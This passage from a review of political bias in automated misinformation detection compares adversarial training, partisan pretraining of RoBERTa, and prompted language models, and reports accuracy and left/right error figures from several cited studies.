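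With only 200 items from each dataset, the gate mostly failed to specialise and sent nearly everything to the same expert. A political version would need many labelled articles for each expert. It would also have no expert for a community missing from the training data, so it could only combine the experts trained on other communities.

### Hiding the political side

Adversarial training tries to make a detector unable to tell which domain an article comes from. An encoder turns each article into a list of numbers, z. One classifier uses z to predict reliability, while a second uses it to guess the domain. Training improves both classifiers, but it adjusts the encoder to help the first and hinder the second. The encoder's objective is to minimise

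L(label) − μ L(domain)

where each L measures how wrong a classifier's predictions are and μ sets how strongly the encoder hides the domain. If training succeeds, z contains no trace of the domain, and the detector has to rely on cues common to all of them. The second classifier needs no reliability labels, so researchers can include unlabelled articles from a new community.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues describe this approach and name several systems that aim for domain-independent representations, but tested none of them, so their comparison does not show whether the approach helps. For political news, each political side would be a domain. The encoder would then have to remove the difference between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which should help if detectors use such phrases as shortcuts.

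The trouble is that unreliable articles are often more common on one side. If z has the same distribution on both sides, any detector that uses only z must flag the same share q of articles on each. Let π(L) and π(R) be the shares of fakes on the left and right. The error rate is then at least |q − π(L)| on the left and |q − π(R)| on the right, so

error on the left + error on the right ≥ |π(R) − π(L)|

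Coders working for Park and colleagues labelled 20% of the articles on the left and 36% of those on the right as fake. A detector that has no information about an article's side will flag the same share of each side, so its error rates on the left and right must add up to at least 16 percentage points. If it flags 20% of each side, it misses at least 44% of the fake articles on the right. If it flags 36%, it wrongly flags at least 20% of the true articles on the left.

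Hiding the political side can also remove evidence that helps detect fakes, as with the Disparate Impact Remover that Park and colleagues tried. If exaggeration is more common on the side with more fakes, it helps the second classifier predict the side, so training pushes the encoder to discard it.

Some people may accept this loss, because a detector that uses politics as evidence of unreliability can be more accurate overall and still wrongly flag many more credible articles on one side, as HOAX did. Hiding the side does less damage if the training articles are resampled so that both sides have the same share of fakes. Exaggeration then no longer reveals an article's politics merely because fakes are more common on one side, so the encoder is less likely to discard that signal. But resampling requires reliability labels from both sides, and researchers don't have them for a community that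 was left out of training.

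## Language models: partisan training text and prompting without labelled examples

A neural detector learns from labelled articles and from the general text used to train its language model, some of which is political. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that this text included a collection of news from September 2016 to February 2019 for DeBERTa-v3, the model used for the results on 488 publishers. A political side can therefore be missing from a detector's labelled articles but present in its earlier training. Larger language models can classify an article from instructions alone, with no labelled articles from either side.

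### Partisan text before any labels

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether unlabelled text can give a detector a political slant in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They used RoBERTa, a model that is tiny by late-2026 standards, but the experiment isolates the effect of the text unusually well.

Feng and colleagues made four versions of RoBERTa by training it further on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. The four collections were about the same size, and a filter removed hateful posts. In this kind of training, a program hides some words in a passage and adjusts the model to fill them in better, so nobody has to label the text. The researchers then trained the original RoBERTa and the four partisan versions as detectors on the same 20,690 labelled items from a PolitiFact collection and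 tested them on another 5,911, so the detectors differed only in the extra text.

They measured the political effect of that text by having each version fill in the blank in "I … with this statement" for the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. On the questionnaire's social scale, which runs from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative), left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small.

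| Extra training text | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.80% | 0.8837 |
| Left-leaning news | 88.61% | 0.8815 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.84% | 0.8725 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.51% | 0.8569 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.01% | 0.8505 |

The overall differences are small, at most 2.8 points of balanced accuracy, but Feng and colleagues report a clearer pattern for individual outlets. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more of it from left-leaning media such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the reverse. These are the scores of the version trained on left-leaning news:

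| Left-leaning outlet | Score | Right-leaning outlet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Huffington Post* | 89.44% | Fox News | 93.10% |
| *New York Times* | 86.08% | *Washington Examiner* | 92.86% |
| CNN | 87.57% | Breitbart | 91.30% |
| NPR | 89.61% | *Washington Times* | 82.35% |
| *Guardian* | 82.22% | *National Review* | 96.30% |

The average score is 87% on left-leaning outlets and 91% on right-leaning ones. That gap alone doesn't show a slant, since the right-leaning items may have been easier to classify. The evidence for a slant comes from comparing different versions on the same outlet, and it probably rests on few items. A score of 93.10% matches 27 correct answers out of 29, and 82.35% matches 14 out of 17. If the samples were that small, one item would change a right-leaning outlet's score by 3 to 7 points.

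Two of the paper's examples, both labelled fake, show the double standard. One quoted Donald Trump on rising crime. Both left-leaning versions flagged it, and neither right-leaning version did. The other quoted Bernie Sanders on the price of water in Flint, Michigan, and the verdicts were reversed. The original RoBERTa flagged both examples.

Unlabelled text may have this effect because learning to fill in hidden words teaches a model which statements are normal in a community. If right-leaning news often describes crime as an epidemic, the model learns to represent that phrase numerically in much the same way as ordinary reporting. The labelled items then teach the detector to classify whatever resembles ordinary reporting as real. There are only about 20,000 of these items, and few are about crime, so the labels may not correct the earlier association.

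In this experiment, further training a language model on one side's unlabelled text made detectors more lenient towards that side's misinformation. This matters when a community is missing from the labelled data, because its unlabelled text is plentiful and training on it is an obvious way to make the model familiar with its vocabulary. A platform that did this with right-leaning text might wrongly flag fewer reliable right-leaning articles but miss more of the fake ones.

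Feng and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to combine the partisan versions into an ensemble, which reached a balanced accuracy of 90.88%, compared with 88.80% for the original RoBERTa. Some of that gain may come from ensembling itself, because combining models often helps even when they differ only by chance. An ensemble of politically neutral versions would have shown how much. The other remedy is to use the slant deliberately, by training the model further on text from communities critical of the side whose misinformation developers want to catch. This could work for a detector with one target, but it would make a general detector more politically biased.

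### Prompted models against trained detectors

A larger language model can classify news without further training. In zero-shot prompting, a researcher gives the model an instruction and the article, then records its answer. Few-shot prompting adds some labelled examples to the instruction. Neither method changes the model's weights. Without a training community A, there is no transfer loss to measure, so the useful comparison is between the model's errors on news from the left and from the right.

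Most published scores do not come from that comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article in their collection. Its MCC was 0.25. Their trained detector scored 0.46 on articles from the years it had trained on and 0.33 on other years. Llama also took longer, at about 70 hours to classify the collection on one graphics processor, compared with about 12.5 hours to train and test each trained detector.

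Two newer models, which both generate a chain of reasoning before answering, did better on a subset of 28,000 articles. The accuracies in the last column are approximate values calculated from the two F1 scores.

| Model | MCC | F1, reliable | F1, unreliable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 73% |
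| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 77% |

The subset puts the trained detector at a disadvantage. It contains at most 120 articles per publisher, so small publishers have far more weight than in the full collection. The detector is weaker on these publishers, since its odds of a correct verdict nearly double with each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles. The F1 scores also imply that unreliable articles make up at least 40% of the subset but at most about 35% of the ordinary test data, so the detector's threshold may be too high for the subset. DeepSeek Reasoner's lead is probably real, but Gemini's is small enough that these two factors might explain it.

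Dell'Oglio and colleagues prompted three models on their ten datasets. The table gives the average of the scores the paper reports as F1, and how many points that average changed when the prompt included labelled examples.

| Model | Without examples | Examples from the same dataset | Examples from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71% | +3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 73% | +1 | −1 |
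| Zephyr-7B-beta | 66% | +2 | +1 |

DeBERTa averaged 83% when trained on each dataset's own articles and 60% when trained on the other nine datasets. Prompting is therefore a reasonable choice when no labels exist for a new kind of news, and adding examples from elsewhere helps little.

The advantage of prompted language models over DeBERTa is much smaller on political news. On the four political datasets, Qwen3-32B averaged 65% without labelled examples, only 4 points above DeBERTa trained on the other datasets, and Llama3-8B matched DeBERTa. On the remaining six datasets, Qwen3-32B averaged 79% and DeBERTa 58%.

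### What the models already know

None of these scores reliably measures how a model would do on unfamiliar news. Verhoeven and colleagues read the reasoning that their two newer models produced and found frequent mentions of people and publishers quoted in the articles, and of their reputations. They conclude that the scores probably overstate how well these models would do on news that is really new to them.

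A language model can predict a news outlet's reliability rating fairly well from the outlet's name alone. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify outlets as reliable or unreliable and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.86 when given the text of an outlet's homepage and 0.78 when given only the web address. The homepage text made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.79 with it and 0.77 with only the address.

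Researchers can deal with this problem in a trained detector by using a publisher split. They can't do the same for a prompted model, because nobody outside the company can remove an outlet from its training text. That text may even include the labels, since Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings and PolitiFact its verdicts on the open web. The ten datasets of Dell'Oglio and colleagues contain nothing later than 2021, so all three models could have learned from articles that debunked the stories in them. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute the prompted models' steady scores to prior knowledge.

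A language model's prior knowledge is useful to a platform when the news comes from known outlets, and least useful for a new hoax site or an obscure partisan blog. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and told them to decline if they did not know a site. All nine gave a rating for only 41% of the sites, and they declined more often for less popular ones.

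### Claims from 2025

Newer material reduces the problem, and single claims don't carry an outlet's name. In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) collected 15,992 claims in five languages from Community Notes from 2025, which are corrections that volunteers write for posts on X. GPT-5.5 turned each post and its note into self-contained claims about politics or finance, labelling a claim false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. In a manual check, 90.3% of the labels agreed with an independent judgement of the facts.

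X displays a note only after contributors with diverse viewpoints have rated it helpful. This rule should limit one-sided labels, but it also excludes claims where the two political sides could not agree on a correction. Those may be the hardest cases for a detector that has to work for both.

Singh and colleagues tested ten models on the latest 3,578 claims. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for the three models that could search the web. A model that called every claim true would score about 39.

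| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search | With web search and the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

Without web search, the other seven models scored from 36.7 (Ministral-8B) to 69.9 (Aya-Expanse-32B). Reasoning without evidence helped GPT-5-nano and Grok 4.3 a great deal but lowered the scores of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about 4 points each. Web search helped every model that had it, and the lowest score with it was higher than the highest score without it.

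These gains may be larger than a platform would see in the first hours of a rumour, because by the time of the test a search could return fact-checks of the same claim, or the correction itself. The last column is even further from ordinary use, because someone has already found the evidence, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Grok 4.3 also dates from 2026, so its training text may include some of the claims.

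*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) is more cautious about web search. It tested models on PolitiFact claims from 2007 to October 2024 and advises the public against relying on the commercial chatbots of the time for political fact-checking. The models did perform well when given a curated database of fact-checks, so the paper recommends that web search prioritize such sources.

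The choice of sources also mattered in the Community Notes test. When Singh and colleagues supplied the links from each note, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5-nano cited many more of the sites that the note writers had used, and their scores rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept citing other sites and did not improve. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but if a verdict depends on which sites a model relies on, a political slant in how it judges outlets could affect its verdicts even on claims that don't name an outlet. The benchmark can't show whether this happens because it reports scores by language and subject, not by political side.

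### Errors on the left and on the right

Loru and colleagues compared the two sides, using homepages from 2,286 English-language outlets. They tested Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. The models did worse on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 32% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 35%.

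For the political comparison, Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 outlets from every combination of political leaning and reliability, so that no group dominated. The language models wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets on the left or in the centre. Trained detectors made the same kind of error in Bozarth and Budak's 2016 election data. Loru and colleagues attribute the language models' error to their training text, in which extreme right-wing rhetoric and misinformation often occur together. The keywords that the models gave as reasons for calling an outlet unreliable included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". A legitimate conservative outlet that covers the same people and controversies could be wrongly flagged because of this association.

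Differences in outlet quality might explain part of the gap. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the outlets with medium credibility on Media Bias/Fact Check as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rated 77% that way. If reliable right-leaning outlets are more often borderline than reliable left-leaning ones, a strict model will flag more of them regardless of their politics. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same NewsGuard score would test this.

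Yang and Menczer came closer to such a test. For 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience in the United States, they subtracted the experts' credibility rating from the model's, then compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models significantly favoured the left: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in its 8B, 70B and 405B sizes. GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini showed no significant slant. With so many sites, even a small slant can be significant, and the paper reports how strong the evidence for each model's slant is but not how large the slant is in rating points.

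The same study shows that a model's slant is easy to change. Yang and Menczer added one sentence to the instructions, which told the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. The Republican role made all nine models favour right-leaning sites, and the Democratic role made all except o1-mini favour left-leaning ones. Feng and colleagues needed a large collection of partisan text to produce a similar effect in RoBERTa. Averaging the ratings from the different roles, much like a partisan ensemble, usually gave results closer to the experts' ratings than either partisan role alone. But it was hardly better than the Independent role alone, which is simpler and cheaper to run.

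In both studies, "too strict" and "too lenient" are relative to expert ratings, so any slant in those ratings would distort the result. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compare ratings of 47 outlets by Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B with those of both experts and surveyed people from different political camps. This can show whose opinions a model's ratings resemble, but a camp's trust in an outlet doesn't prove the outlet is accurate.

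Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. This difference doesn't measure the bots' errors, because the posts themselves may differ in accuracy, and earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and with crowds found the same pattern. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Comparing the bots' error rates for each party would take many more than 100 posts, especially since professionals often disagree.
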